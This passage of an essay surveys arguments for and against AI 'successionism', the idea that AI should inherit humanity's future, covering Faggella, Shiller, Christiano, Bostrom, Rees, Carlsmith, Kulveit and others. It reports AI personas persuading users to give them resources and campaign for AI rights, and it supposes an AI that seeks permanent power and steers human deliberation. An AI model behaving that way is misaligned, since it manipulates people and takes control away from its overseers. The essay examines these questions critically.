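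One accelerationist reply, from Andreessen, is that delaying AI harms people now, because some will die of diseases it might have cured. This matters a great deal to anyone who cares about humans, but it is of little use to a successionist who cares about the growth of intelligence across the galaxy.

The other reply suits Verdon better. A delay might never end, because the authority enforcing it might become permanent or a war might destroy civilisation before anyone lifted it. The whole future would then be lost, and even a one in a thousand chance of this would outweigh a much smaller gain in safety. Bostrom's arithmetic applies equally to both dangers, so it cannot show which is greater. The reply is much stronger against an open-ended prohibition, such as the one in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, than against a delay with a fixed end that nobody can easily extend.

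## The worthy successor, and risk researchers who would accept one

Daniel Faggella agrees with Verdon that intelligence does not have to stay human, but he thinks a race to build AI would probably end badly. Unlike Sutton and Verdon, who mostly ask which intelligence will win, he asks which one would deserve to win. He runs Emerj AI Research, a market research company, and hosts The Trajectory, a podcast on which he asks researchers and policymakers what should come after humanity. In *AI After Us* (Wright and Faggella, 2026), an interview with the journalist Robert Wright, Faggella discusses how positive psychology, the study of what makes lives go well, led him to AI.

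### What makes a successor worthy

In *A Worthy Successor*, Faggella argues that the great moral aim of artificial general intelligence should be to create such a successor. His test is whether you "would gladly prefer" its rule to humanity's. Resignation like that of the laboratory employee Teslo met doesn't pass this test.

Faggella thinks a worthy successor must have two traits. The first is consciousness, meaning that the successor has subjective experience. The second is autopoiesis, a word the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined for the way a living cell keeps producing its own parts. Faggella uses it more broadly, for the ability to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. He believes that most of the value in the universe is still undiscovered. Just as a fish could not have wanted music, a successor might find things worth having that no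 human can imagine.

Many powerful AIs would lack one of the two traits. An AI that cured every disease and settled the galaxy without feeling anything would lack the first. A planet of computers that held one pleasant sensation forever would have the first but lack the second. Verdon's principles give no clear reason to reject the unfeeling AI, but Faggella would regard its victory as a disaster.

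Competition does not select for either trait. A company earns no more from a customer-service system that has feelings than from an equally capable one without them, and it might earn less if systems with feelings had legal rights. Armies likewise want weapons that help them win. Faggella therefore expects an arms race to produce an unworthy successor, and he wants international coordination to influence what companies build and make their projects more transparent.

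He also sorts opinions about AI on a grid. One axis is how far beyond humanity a person wants intelligence to develop, and the other is how tightly they want authorities to govern the process. Someone can share Verdon's ambition for how far intelligence should develop and still want the process governed as strictly as Bengio does.

Faggella held symposiums on the worthy successor in San Francisco in June 2025 and in New York that September. Kylie Robison reported in Wired that about 100 guests attended the San Francisco event, in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. Faggella told her the event was about the transition to posthuman intelligence, not about AI that serves humanity forever as a tool. He also described his project to her as an advocacy group "for the slowdown of AI progress, if anything".

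The other speakers in San Francisco gave little support for building AI quickly. The writer Ginevra Davis doubted that anyone could translate human values into AI, and proposed building AI that would look for deeper values that humans have not found yet. The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson argued that if value lies in consciousness, building AI without understanding consciousness is risky, because people might enslave an AI that can suffer or trust one that can't.

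Faggella's two traits do not include kindness. A conscious tyrant that kept discovering new powers and pleasures would have both traits, but few people would want it to rule the world. The traits therefore make more sense as minimum requirements than as a complete test. Even then, someone has to judge whether a particular AI is morally valuable enough, and people who disagree about what is valuable will disagree about which AIs pass.

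Faggella and many AI risk experts could support the same treaty today for different reasons. Faggella wants controls on AI so that humanity can eventually give up power well. If an AI seemed to pass his test, he would have a reason to lift the controls, while an ally who wanted permanent human rule would insist on keeping them.

### The argument that replacement could be better

Faggella's view relies on a philosophical argument that others have defended with more care. It has four premises:

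1. How much a being's experiences matter does not depend on its species, or on whether it consists of cells or silicon.
2. People could build AIs whose lives contain much more of what matters than human lives do.
3. Humans and these AIs would compete for limited resources, so a world that the AIs had to themselves would contain more value than one they shared with humans.
4. People have a strong moral reason to bring about a much better future if it costs them comparatively little.

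The first three premises imply that replacing humanity could make the future better. The fourth turns this into a duty.

The philosopher Derek Shiller focused on the duty to replace humanity in his 2017 *Bioethics* paper, "In Defense of Artificial Replacement". He found it plausible, and largely assumed, that people will soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose. If they can, he argued, "we should engineer our extinction" and devote the planet's resources to creatures with better lives.

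Shiller's argument assumes a comparatively small cost to people now alive, so it could not justify killing them, even though its conclusion sounds murderous. It fits much better with a peaceful end, in which people live out their lives and stop having children.

Shiller's fourth premise is attractive because most people already believe something like it. They think the living should accept some inconvenience to leave a cooler planet to people born in 2150. Climate policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so it affects which people will exist in 2150 as well as how well they live. If people have a duty to leave a better world to whoever comes next, a defender of Shiller can ask why it matters if those successors are artificial.

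Making life good for whoever will exist is different, though, from choosing who exists so that life is as good as possible. A couple who learned that their neighbours' children would probably be happier than their own would have no duty to remain childless so that the neighbours could have more. The loss might not be small either, since many people want children and grandchildren, and much of what they work for would lose its purpose if nobody came after them. Someone who gives extra weight to humanity because it is their own kind can also reject the argument, regardless of the total value.

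Shiller mostly assumes the second premise, so it needs a separate defence. *Superhuman Moral Standing*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, questions the common belief that humans have the highest possible moral standing. Killing a human is worse than killing a frog, and he asks whether some future being could have priority over us as we do over frogs. He identifies three possible paths to such standing. The first is quantitative, in that a being might have far more of whatever gives humans their standing.

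In a 2021 paper on sharing the world with digital minds, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom distinguished "super-patients" from "super-beneficiaries". A super-patient would have a higher moral status than a human, so its interests would count for more than equally strong human interests. A super-beneficiary would have no higher status, but would get much more wellbeing from the same resources. A digital mind could be a super-beneficiary because it ran faster than a brain and so had more experience each hour, because it cost little to run, or because its designers had given it a happier temperament than evolution gave us.

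Super-beneficiaries make the second premise easier to defend, because one can accept them and still hold that all persons are equal. If we give a loaf of bread to a starving person rather than to someone who has just eaten, because the starving person gets more from it, we don't imply that the other person matters less. But this comparison also shows how much the argument assumes, since most people would share a loaf with someone who needed it, but far fewer would agree to disappear so that someone else could enjoy all the bread.

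### Christiano's good successor

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, asked in "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018) when an AI that does not share human preferences would still make a good successor. He defended a limited version of the second premise, writing that AI systems might spread through the universe and do well on their own terms, and that people might be happy for them. But he thought that only some AIs would deserve this reaction, and that building aligned AI was by far the most likely way to get a good outcome.

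By his standard, an AI is a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9 on average. A good successor's future must therefore be at least nine-tenths as good as the one people could expect from aligned AI.

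An article in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets a lower standard. It argues that the future will probably be far from ideal by default, so a handoff to AIs that pursue the good only has to be better than the likely alternative. If the default future were worth 0.3 on Christiano's scale, a successor worth 0.4 would meet this standard but not his.

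The lower standard is right if people must choose between a handover today and a mediocre future. But they may be able to wait and decide after learning more about AI. A successor that beats the default future may be much worse than one people could build after another fifty years of research. People who expect a catastrophe soon have more reason to accept the lower standard, because they see waiting as more dangerous.

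Christiano also distinguished whether an AI can suffer or enjoy its existence from whether what it wants is good, two questions that people easily confuse. An AI could suffer terribly and also want to cover the galaxy with something worthless. People would then have a strong reason not to mistreat it, but no reason to let it run anything. Similarly, babies' experiences matter as much as anyone's, but that doesn't qualify them to govern. The argument for replacement is weak here because it can make it seem that a being deserves power if its experiences matter.

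Moravec and Sutton both compare AIs to children. Christiano answered that it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to the corporations people create. He imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and pursuing some strange goal derived from profit. He didn't claim that the corporate comparison was correct, and he thought neither comparison was enough to decide whether to be happy about an AI's success.

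Christiano's best candidate for a good successor that does not share our preferences is a civilisation of intelligent aliens produced by simulating evolution. Unlike today's AI systems, these aliens would have acquired their values in roughly the way humans did. They might also one day face the same decision about a civilisation they had simulated. Christiano saw a case for treating them as we would want them to treat us if our places were reversed. The case is weaker for an AI that a company has trained to please customers, because its history is much less like ours.

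Christiano was mainly asking what successors would do with other stars and galaxies, not what would happen to people on Earth. An AI could therefore pass his test and still be terrible for the people living alongside it. He also admitted that the topic scared him a little, since it might encourage people to hope for the best without good reason.

### Leaving room for humans

The third premise, that humans and AIs would compete for the same resources, looks weakest once the resources include other galaxies. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom supposed for the sake of argument that morality required filling the universe with as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence could do this nearly everywhere and set aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals. There are at least a hundred billion other galaxies, so this would give up only a tiny fraction of the possible pleasure.

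He and Shulman later compared three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants as much total wellbeing as possible would find the third division about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world much richer. If total wealth grew a millionfold, for example, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times what humanity has today.

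Forethought proposes a similar deal, in which current human values would govern nearby space and distant space would be used to produce as much value as possible. These proposals remove most of the reason for replacing humanity altogether. A successionist who insisted on having Earth too would take almost everything from its inhabitants for almost no gain.

However, a share of the resources would not give humans the power to protect it. If AIs control nearly everything, humans keep their galaxy only as long as the AIs respect the agreement. Bostrom's proposal therefore needs AIs that keep promises to beings who cannot punish them. Sutton's decentralised cooperation has the same problem, and having a larger universe to share does not solve it.

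Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. By this definition, a future in which humans died out and AIs flourished might not be an existential catastrophe. But he doesn't assume that AIs would flourish in the way that matters. In *Superintelligence*, he described "a Disneyland without children", a society full of economic and technological marvels with nobody left to enjoy them.

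In his 2024 paper "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host", Bostrom went further in questioning permanent human rule. By "cosmic host" he means powerful beings or civilisations that may already exist elsewhere and may have norms about how newcomers should behave. He argued that people may have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that would be a good citizen of this community. He wrote that insisting that "our own norms must at all cost prevail" may be objectionable and unwise.

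The cosmic host may not exist, and nobody knows what its norms would be if it did. A weaker form of his argument doesn't need the host and relies only on something many people already think, that it is wrong for one group to demand that its interests always come first. Accepting this gives humans a reason to share with other minds, but not to let those minds decide everything.

Bostrom also argued in *Superintelligence* that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. One way to do this, which Eliezer Yudkowsky first proposed, is to have the AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Such an AI might gain decisive power, but would use it to carry out those wishes.

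It is hard to decide whether this counts as a handover. Humans would no longer make the final decision and could not correct the AI if it misread them, but it would be trying to do what they wanted. Forethought observes that, on many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is what we would want after ideal reflection. If so, an AI that pursues the good and one that pursues our considered wishes may do the same things. But people have never completed that reflection, so they could not check the AI's answer against the result and would have to trust it.

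Bostrom would accept a future in which AIs have nearly all the resources and humanity is one civilisation among many. He does not argue that humans should give way entirely, and he wants everyone to benefit. He could be called a conditional successionist if AIs also made the most important decisions in that future, but his writing supports sharing much more clearly than replacement.

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Émile P. Torres argues that the term "AI successionism" hides how many people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to take over from our biological species, even though they reject replacement by AI. They want to become these posthumans themselves, and hope that an aligned superintelligence will let them merge with machines or upload their minds to computers.

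Torres is right that a person who stays biological could lose out in either case. A family that wants to go on living on Earth may not care whether the minds that need its land began as software or as wealthy humans. But the distinction still matters for who makes the choice. If everyone had a real chance to decide, and those who refused kept their homes and their votes, people could become posthuman without taking the future away from anyone. A few company founders who privately decided to transform themselves and rule everyone else would violate collective self-determination just as a hostile AI would.

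### Succession beyond the reach of regulators

Other people in the risk field besides Christiano and Bostrom have taken succession seriously. Panickssery, in *why i am not a successionist*, has the impression that a large fraction of the AI safety community would endorse humans being replaced by a sufficiently aligned AI. Martin Rees, the cosmologist who co-founded CSER and signed the 2023 statement on extinction, is one of the most senior people to have said that it might be right for humans to give way to successors.

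In *On the Future* (2018), Rees notes that the Sun formed about 4.5 billion years ago and has about six billion years left before its fuel runs out. He does not expect the creatures that watch it die to be human, since evolution turned microbes into us in much less than six billion years. He also expects the next changes to be much faster, because intelligent beings will design them instead of waiting for natural selection.

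Brains have limits of size and metabolism that electronic minds do not share. Like Schmidhuber, Rees expects machines to do better than humans away from Earth.

His attitude to this future depends on whether the machines are conscious. If they were zombies, beings that act intelligently but experience nothing, he thinks a posthuman future would seem bleak. If they are conscious, he asks, "why should we not welcome the prospect of their future hegemony?" But consciousness alone is a weak reason to welcome someone's rule, since every human dictator has been conscious too.

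In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an episode of his podcast, Faggella describes Rees as believing that humanity is a stepping stone to artificial minds that will build their own successors. By Faggella's account, Rees thinks losing our species would be less tragic than wasting the chance to start a much more diverse and capable future. This summary makes Rees sound more eager for succession than his book does. The book is the better guide to Rees's own view, since Faggella hopes to persuade people of the view he describes.

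Rees thinks that societies on Earth should restrict genetic modification and cyborg technology, for ethical and practical reasons, and he does not propose that governments or AI companies hand over power. But he expects a few adventurers to settle on Mars, where regulators could not easily reach them and they would have strong reasons to redesign themselves. He would wish them luck. In his account, these pioneers or their descendants begin the posthuman era, possibly followed by entirely electronic minds.

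A few emigrants would then make the choice. This is fair if their descendants affect only places where nobody else lives. If those descendants became powerful enough to decide what happens on Earth, the emigrants would have chosen for eight billion people. In Moravec's similar arrangement, the wild machines eventually return for Earth. To respect everyone else's choice, Rees's version would need a way to prevent this.

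Rees can therefore be called a successionist about the distant future, provided the successors are conscious. For Earth in this century, he supports many of the same restrictions as colleagues who would never accept a successor. He has spent much of his later career warning about engineered diseases, cyberattacks and other ways small groups could cause a global disaster. Someone who sees humanity as a stage before its successors still has a reason to keep it from collapsing before they exist.

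### A wiser civilisation as the successor

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked on AI risk as a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, gave his personal view in another interview for the podcast. Faggella reports in *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"* that Carlsmith uses "successor" differently, to mean a civilisation that has grown wiser rather than a single entity. AI's part is to provide tools that help people think more clearly, do better philosophy and find out what is actually good.

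In Carlsmith's picture, humanity grows wiser and remains the steward of the future, so it isn't replaced. His appearance in a series called "Worthy Successor" therefore doesn't make him a successionist. Similarly, signing a statement on extinction doesn't make someone an advocate of permanent human rule.

His other work supports this reading. He first released the report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in 2021. In it, he divided the danger into six steps and estimated how likely each was if the earlier ones had happened. He gave a 95% probability to the final step, that the disempowerment of humanity by misaligned AI would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who expected most AIs to make good successors would have chosen a much lower number.

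Carlsmith has also taken seriously the charge that fear of AI is prejudice. In his 2024 essays *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, he asked whether people who worry about AI are treating it as alien in a way they would later regret. He wanted people to approach artificial minds with some gentleness. But he also pointed out that AIs that killed people or seized power would be committing familiar wrongs, which people can object to without objecting to AIs for being artificial.

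Carlsmith leaves some room for AI power. His account of what it would mean to solve the alignment problem includes avoiding "a bad form of AI takeover", which implies that some form might not be bad. A wiser civilisation might one day decide to let AIs vote, govern or even have the last word. This would be compatible with collective self-determination, because the civilisation would decide after doing the thinking Carlsmith wants it to do. He accepts that humanity may have more to learn about who should run the future, which is a reason not to settle the question permanently either way.

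One weakness of his approach is that people who rely on AI to become wiser may be led to whatever conclusion the AI favours. If an AI chooses which evidence a committee reads, drafts its arguments and answers its objections, the committee may vote for a handover that the AI has in effect already decided on. Moravec's robot companies could steer voters in the same way. To prevent this, the tools would have to help people reach conclusions that the tools' makers did not plan, including that people should rely on AI less.

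### An AI that says it has rich experience

Suppose a company builds an AI far more capable than any government. The AI has behaved kindly for ten years. It says that its inner life is as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a frog's, and asks people to let it decide the future. Researchers examine it and cannot tell whether the claim is true.

An AI's statements about whether it is conscious are poor evidence on their own. AI systems that learn from human writing learn to describe feelings, whether or not they have any, and a company can train the same system to claim experience or to deny it. Researchers can instead look for internal structures that are important according to theories of consciousness. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of such indicators, including a workspace that makes information available to many parts of a system at once. But the theories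 conflict, and on some views only living things can be conscious, so experts could still disagree about an AI that had every indicator on the list.

If the AI kept inventing new sciences, arts and ways of thinking for ten years, this would be good evidence that it could keep developing, which is one of the two traits Faggella requires of a successor. The other is consciousness, which would remain in doubt, so the AI would not yet have passed his test and he would have reason to want more research before any handover. If he waived the consciousness requirement, he would be accepting that an unfeeling machine might be as good a successor as a conscious one.

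Someone who accepted Shiller's premises might try to replace proof with probabilities. Suppose a future with only humans is worth 1, and a future with only AIs is worth *k* if they are conscious and 0 if they are not. If *p* is the probability that they are conscious, replacement is worth *pk* on average, which is more than the human future whenever *pk* is greater than 1. If *k* is 1,000 and *p* is 1%, replacing everyone is worth 10, even though there is a 99% chance that the AIs feel nothing.

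But this calculation leaves out the option of sharing resources. Suppose, using Shulman and Bostrom's figures, that humans keep 0.01% of the resources and still get 0.9 of the value they would have had alone. Sharing is then worth 0.9 + 0.9999*pk*, or about 10.9 in this example. It beats replacement as long as *pk* is below 9,000, and above that it falls short by less than 0.01%. If the AI feels nothing, sharing still leaves a future worth 0.9, compared with zero under replacement. Uncertainty about AI consciousness therefore gives even someone who puts no special weight on humans a reason to keep them around, provided that the AI would honour the arrangement.

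Even with proof that an AI was conscious, Christiano would need to know what it wanted to do with the universe, and whether the result would be at least nine-tenths as good as what aligned AI could achieve. He also warned that developers will be able to build AI systems designed to arouse sympathy. A system like his automated PepsiCo could seem more human than humans do, and anyone who doubted it might look like a moral monster. Its ten years of kind behavior would be more reassuring if it had behaved well when it believed that nobody was watching and that it could gain by cheating.

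Rees gives consciousness more weight than Christiano does, so he would have reason to wait for stronger evidence that an AI was conscious. If the evidence were convincing, his question about why people should not welcome the AI's rule would apply. But he expects succession to begin with pioneers in space, who might build such an AI without asking anyone on Earth or settling whether it was conscious. His condition for welcoming succession would not give anyone the power to prevent succession by an AI that wasn't conscious.

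For Carlsmith, the natural response would be to study the question with less powerful and better understood AI systems, while people kept the ability to change their minds. The AI is asking for permanent power, and a civilisation that expects to become wiser has reason to delay so large a choice. The AI might well deserve protection in the meantime, but protecting it would not require giving it that power.

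Bostrom also treats caring for AI systems as separate from giving them control. He and Shulman have suggested precautions that take few resources for AI systems that might matter morally, such as storing their data so that people could revive or compensate them later. The AI in this case might receive legal protection and a large share of the resources in space before anyone had proved that it was conscious. Bostrom would have reason to refuse any deal that left no secure place for humans, however rich the AI's experience was, because the AI would give up very little by sharing.

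Waiting for proof could still be a serious wrong. If the AI is telling the truth, people are keeping a being with an extraordinary inner life under their control for years, perhaps decades, because they cannot think of a good enough test. Storing its data would not make up for this if it suffered while it waited. The risk is a reason to treat it well, to let it refuse work it finds distressing, and to study consciousness before building more such systems, because each new one might be another mind that people are wronging.

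## The case for humanity keeping its own future

Someone can want people to treat a conscious AI well and still not want it to inherit the future. Opponents of succession give four arguments for this position, based on partiality, consent, uncertainty and the source of value. A person can accept any one of them and reject the rest, and they do not all support the same kind of human control.

### Preferring one's own kind

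Successionists often ask why value should depend on having a biological body. In *why i am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery concedes that defining value this way would be hard to justify. She opposes succession because she prefers her own kind. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and she objects that successionists leave no room for this preference. She doesn't expect strangers to prefer her family to their own, but she expects them to agree that people may prefer their own families and to share her wish that humanity go on existing.

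The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar preference in his lecture *The Human Prejudice*. He argued that people can give humans special weight simply because humans are "more important to us", without believing, as critics suppose, that humans matter most in the scheme of things. When we hear that humans are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how rational or self-aware they are.

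Peter Singer calls this attitude speciesism. Critics use the word to evoke racism and sexism, but Williams thought those prejudices had worked differently. Racists rarely treated a person's race as a sufficient reason by itself. When challenged, they fell back on false claims about intelligence or character. People who say "it's a human being" usually have nothing to add, because for them this is already the reason.

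Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, reports the bioethicist Julian Savulescu's objection that a racist could also drop the false claims and treat race as a basic reason. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these prejudices have usually worked, and that Williams himself admitted the difference doesn't prove the preference for humans is acceptable. The defence of that preference therefore needs further support.

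Williams also imagined aliens, smarter and better than us, who concluded that the universe would improve without our prejudices, or without us. He suspected that people who value only properties such as rationality would have no principled way to resist. Others could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a small nation resists absorption by a larger one. Faggella wants people to face the same choice, with a worthy successor in place of the aliens.

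The comparison with nations also gives successionists a powerful reply. Loyalty to one's own group has excused some of the worst things people have done to each other, as Williams knew. A white South African who defended apartheid could say that he didn't claim his people were superior and merely preferred them. Calling the preference hardwired, as Panickssery does, doesn't answer this objection. A commenter under her post described also having a hardwired wish to hurt opponents, which the commenter worked hard to suppress.

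One test for telling acceptable partiality from apartheid is whether it takes anything from anyone. A father may pay for his own daughter's piano lessons and not for those of his neighbour's daughter, but he may not stop the neighbour's daughter from competing so that his own can win. Apartheid took land, votes and freedom from people who already existed. People who decline to create a successor take nothing from it, because it does not exist. Partiality is therefore a strong reason not to build humanity's replacement, but a much weaker reason to deny rights to conscious AIs once they exist.

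Williams's argument would also be harder to apply to an AI that could argue its own case. He noticed that animals can't ask people to justify themselves, so the only moral question about them is how humans should treat them. Oppressed human groups "come of age" when they speak for themselves. Such an AI would be more like those groups, and humans would have to defend "it's a human being" as a reason to a listener who isn't one. Grau leaves room for this challenge. He thinks being human matters morally but doesn't try to say how much, and he accepts that a non-human animal could sometimes have equal or even higher standing.

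According to the abstract of *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Savulescu also complains that Williams ignores how arbitrary species membership is. This matters if people change themselves. Panickssery could accept descendants very unlike her if the change were extremely gradual and each generation endorsed the next. She compares this with our evolution from apes. She contrasts it with a case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

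She even thinks she might edit herself, gene by gene, into her own distant descendant if she could reflect on every step. So she is protecting a line of descent more than a species. Her comparison with apes must rest mostly on descent, since apes never endorsed the changes that led to humans.

### Who may give the future away

The argument from consent holds that the future belongs to everyone, so no researcher or company may give it away. Because this argument concerns who may decide, it should persuade even people who would love a worthy successor, whereas an appeal to partiality toward humanity persuades only people who feel that partiality.

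Jan Kulveit, who also worked on gradual disempowerment, treats this as a matter of basic legitimacy in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He writes that most humans want their children to inherit the future, and that successionists could get their way mainly by force or trickery. Teslo's account of San Francisco involves neither. Within three weeks of moving there, she learned that many people see yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. The laboratory employee she spoke to seemed to think someone else had already settled the matter, and nobody in her account had consulted the rest of humanity.

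Successionists can answer that nobody consented to the present order. No one alive voted for nation states, private property or the internal combustion engine. If a change were wrong whenever someone objected, abolishing slavery would have been wrong, because slave owners objected. A ban on succession would also impose a future on people who wanted a different one.

This reply shows that consent can't mean unanimity, but it doesn't make consent irrelevant. A tenant who never chose her landlord can still object when a stranger sells her home. Though unjust, the present order leaves people ways to change it, which they have used to bring down dictators and rewrite property law. A permanent handover would remove those ways unless the successor chose to give them back. Unlike abolition, which gave more people a say in their own lives, a handover would take that say away from everybody.

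Kulveit goes further, arguing that people alive today have no right to make such a decision for everyone who might come later, and that extinction would betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here. The appeal to ancestors would also count against religious freedom and votes for women, which many of them would have hated. The argument about later people is better, but taken strictly it would forbid every generation to hand over power, because each has later ones to think of. Kulveit doesn't take it that far, and allows that a much wiser humanity might choose some kind of handover after reflection.

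### Deciding before the evidence is in

Humanity has good reason to wait until it is wiser, because nobody can yet tell whether an AI is conscious or would use power well, and a mistake might be permanent. Kulveit adds that people don't fully understand consciousness, meaning or value. If they replaced humanity now, they could destroy something good before finding out what it was.

Successionists can accept all of this and point out that it supports delay, not refusal. A small calculation shows how far they are right. Suppose that a worthy successor would make the future worth 1, an unworthy one would make it worth 0, and a future under human control is worth *h*. If *p* is the probability that a given AI is worthy, an immediate handover is worth *p* on average. If people wait until they can tell, they can hand over to a worthy AI and refuse an unworthy one. If the delay costs *c*, waiting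 is worth:

*p* + (1 − *p*)*h* − *c*

Waiting is therefore better whenever (1 − *p*)*h* is greater than *c*. If people are 90% sure of the AI and *h* is 0.4, they should wait as long as they would lose less than 4% of the best possible future by delaying. The benefit of waiting shrinks as *p* approaches 1, and someone who is certain of the AI has no reason to wait.

The calculation assumes that people will eventually be able to judge a successor, but Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. Some personas of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, persuaded users to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights, though few people would want GPT-4o to run the future. If AI systems become persuasive faster than people learn to examine them, people in fifty years may feel surer about a successor but have worse reasons.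 Delay would then help only if researchers used it to develop ways of checking an AI that don't rely on what the AI tells them.

Kulveit wants humans to become smarter and wiser, individually and collectively, before they consider a handover. AI is improving much faster than people are, so accelerationists have some reason to worry that the delay might never end.

However, Kulveit also thinks successionists often use a motte-and-bailey, defending a modest claim when challenged and returning to a bold one afterwards. The modest claim is that some form of succession may one day be desirable, and the bold one is that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. Someone who replies that uncertainty supports only delay is defending the modest claim, which gives them no grounds to oppose people who want to prevent a handover now.

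### Value to whom

Opponents can also question the standard successionists use to call a successor better. In her 2026 Vox essay calling for a new humanism, Sigal Samuel asks to whom a successor would be more valuable. She holds that value is always value to someone rather than value from a cosmic vantage point, and that humans are valuable to humans.

Williams had reasoned similarly, and part of his argument applies to Sutton and others who look at humanity from the point of view of the universe. People who feel that humans are insignificant still hold the old belief in cosmic importance, because they imagine a scale on which humans score very low, and humans can't score low if there is no such scale. Williams also remarked that insects are truly wonderful, so even if there were a cosmic ranking of creatures by how amazing they are, it wouldn't be clear that humans or AIs came first.

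The philosopher Shannon Vallor challenges the standard on different grounds in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024). She argues that talk of "superhuman" AI erases what is most important about being human. Even if a system beat every human at a long list of tasks, only someone who thought that people matter because of the tasks they perform would conclude that it was a better kind of person.

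*What’s driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026) appears to reproduce Samuel's interview with Vallor. Vallor suggests that the dynamism of being alive "is itself the gift". Samuel objects that people hunger for a story about overcoming suffering and making things better than ever. Vallor accepts this, but thinks that people who have what they need and are free from fear will find their own ways to transcend their present condition. On this view, people can satisfy that hunger without a successor.

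Moral realists, who hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, have a serious reply to Samuel and Williams. Savulescu gives the example of suffering, and says people can believe it is bad without believing in a cosmic order. Agony would still be bad for an animal or an AI even if every human approved of it. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university teaching notes, makes the related point that humans can take only a human point of view, but this doesn't settle whether they are more important than other species.

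*Science and Speciesism* notes that Singer drew on Sidgwick's impartial version of the point of view of the universe. Sidgwick qualified the phrase with "if I may say so", which suggests that he did not mean it literally. In *The point of view of the universe*, Williams objected that this standpoint requires people to justify their lives from outside the commitments that make them who they are.

In "The Human Prejudice", Williams added that an observer who took on all the world's suffering would find it unendurable, and that anyone guided by such an observer would want to annihilate the planet. That conclusion is hasty, since a fair observer would presumably take on all the world's joy as well. Williams argues more convincingly, and Grau also stresses, that people need no outside standpoint to care about animals, because sympathy beyond one's own group is already a human trait.

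The realists are right that suffering doesn't become acceptable because humans approve of it. But a realist can still agree with Samuel that value is always value to someone, since suffering is bad for whoever suffers. That view is a problem for Verdon and Schmidhuber, because their futures might contain nobody who experiences anything.

This is much less of a problem for Shiller, who wants humanity to make way for beings with better lives. A conscious AI would be someone, and its life could be good for it. Opponents have to reject his argument on other grounds, such as partiality or consent. A moral realist can also reject it, by holding that it is objectively wrong to deprive people of a say in their future.

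Williams allowed for a point of view that is neither human nor cosmic, that of other creatures whose judgement people could respect. An AI might one day have such a point of view. Humans and the AI would then have different values, perhaps with no neutral way to rank one set above the other. That is a reason for them to negotiate rather than for humans to give way.

Samuel concedes to successionists that we can't expect humans to look the same in a thousand or a million years. She also finds that classical humanism has no good way to decide which technological changes to accept. She offers her new humanism to fill that gap, so her view allows humanity to change.

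### Why successionist ideas spread

Kulveit tries to explain why people adopt successionism, whether or not it is true. He starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that pull against each other. His explanation has four steps:

1. Most people who advance AI know the basic arguments that it could be dangerous, yet they also want to see themselves as good.
2. Other thoughts add to the discomfort, including grief at becoming obsolete, dread of catastrophe, fear of being on the wrong side of history, and the long experience that technical progress makes life better.
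3. People recombine ideas they already have, and the combinations that relieve the discomfort tend to spread.
4. Successionism relieves it because it makes AI developers the heroes, puts them on the right side of history and promises that the future will be good.

The ideas that people recombine are mostly old. Kulveit lists contempt for human failings, the extension of anti-racism to digital minds, the view of AIs as children, faith in inevitable progress, and the celebration of strength. He also thinks AI systems can now spread these ideas themselves. Users may give more time and protection to a chatbot persona that claims to be conscious, so such personas tend to survive.

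Kulveit expects the pressure to be greatest among people who work close to advanced AI, and to grow as such AI approaches. Teslo's impression of San Francisco fits this, though a newcomer's conversations over three weeks are weak evidence. Moravec fits less well, because he was cheerful about succession in the 1980s, when far fewer people worried about AI. Kulveit could answer that Moravec supplied an idea that others later found comforting.

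Kulveit's account also gives no reason to expect a particular researcher to choose successionism, only a reason to expect some comforting belief to spread. He notes that other beliefs relieve the same discomfort, such as the belief that the risk is low or that it is better for good people to build advanced AI first, and he considers successionism less common than these.

Successionism could be true even if people believe it because they can't bear the alternative. Kulveit says he is setting aside the question of whether it is true, and he argues against it separately in an appendix. One commenter complained that he should have answered successionists' arguments before explaining their psychology, and that someone could write much the same account of AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the ideas surrounding AI doom.

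Opponents of succession have reason to be careful about rejecting an attitude because of where it came from. Panickssery says that biology gave her the preference for her own kind. If explaining the origin of an attitude were enough to refute it, it would also refute her preference and love of one's family.

An explanation of this kind can still affect how much weight a person's testimony deserves. Suppose an AI lab employee would have come to accept succession whether or not it was a good idea, because accepting it relieves his distress. His acceptance is then poor evidence that succession is good, but his arguments should still be judged on their merits. The same applies to an employee who fears AI because all her friends do.

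### Which arguments support permanent human rule

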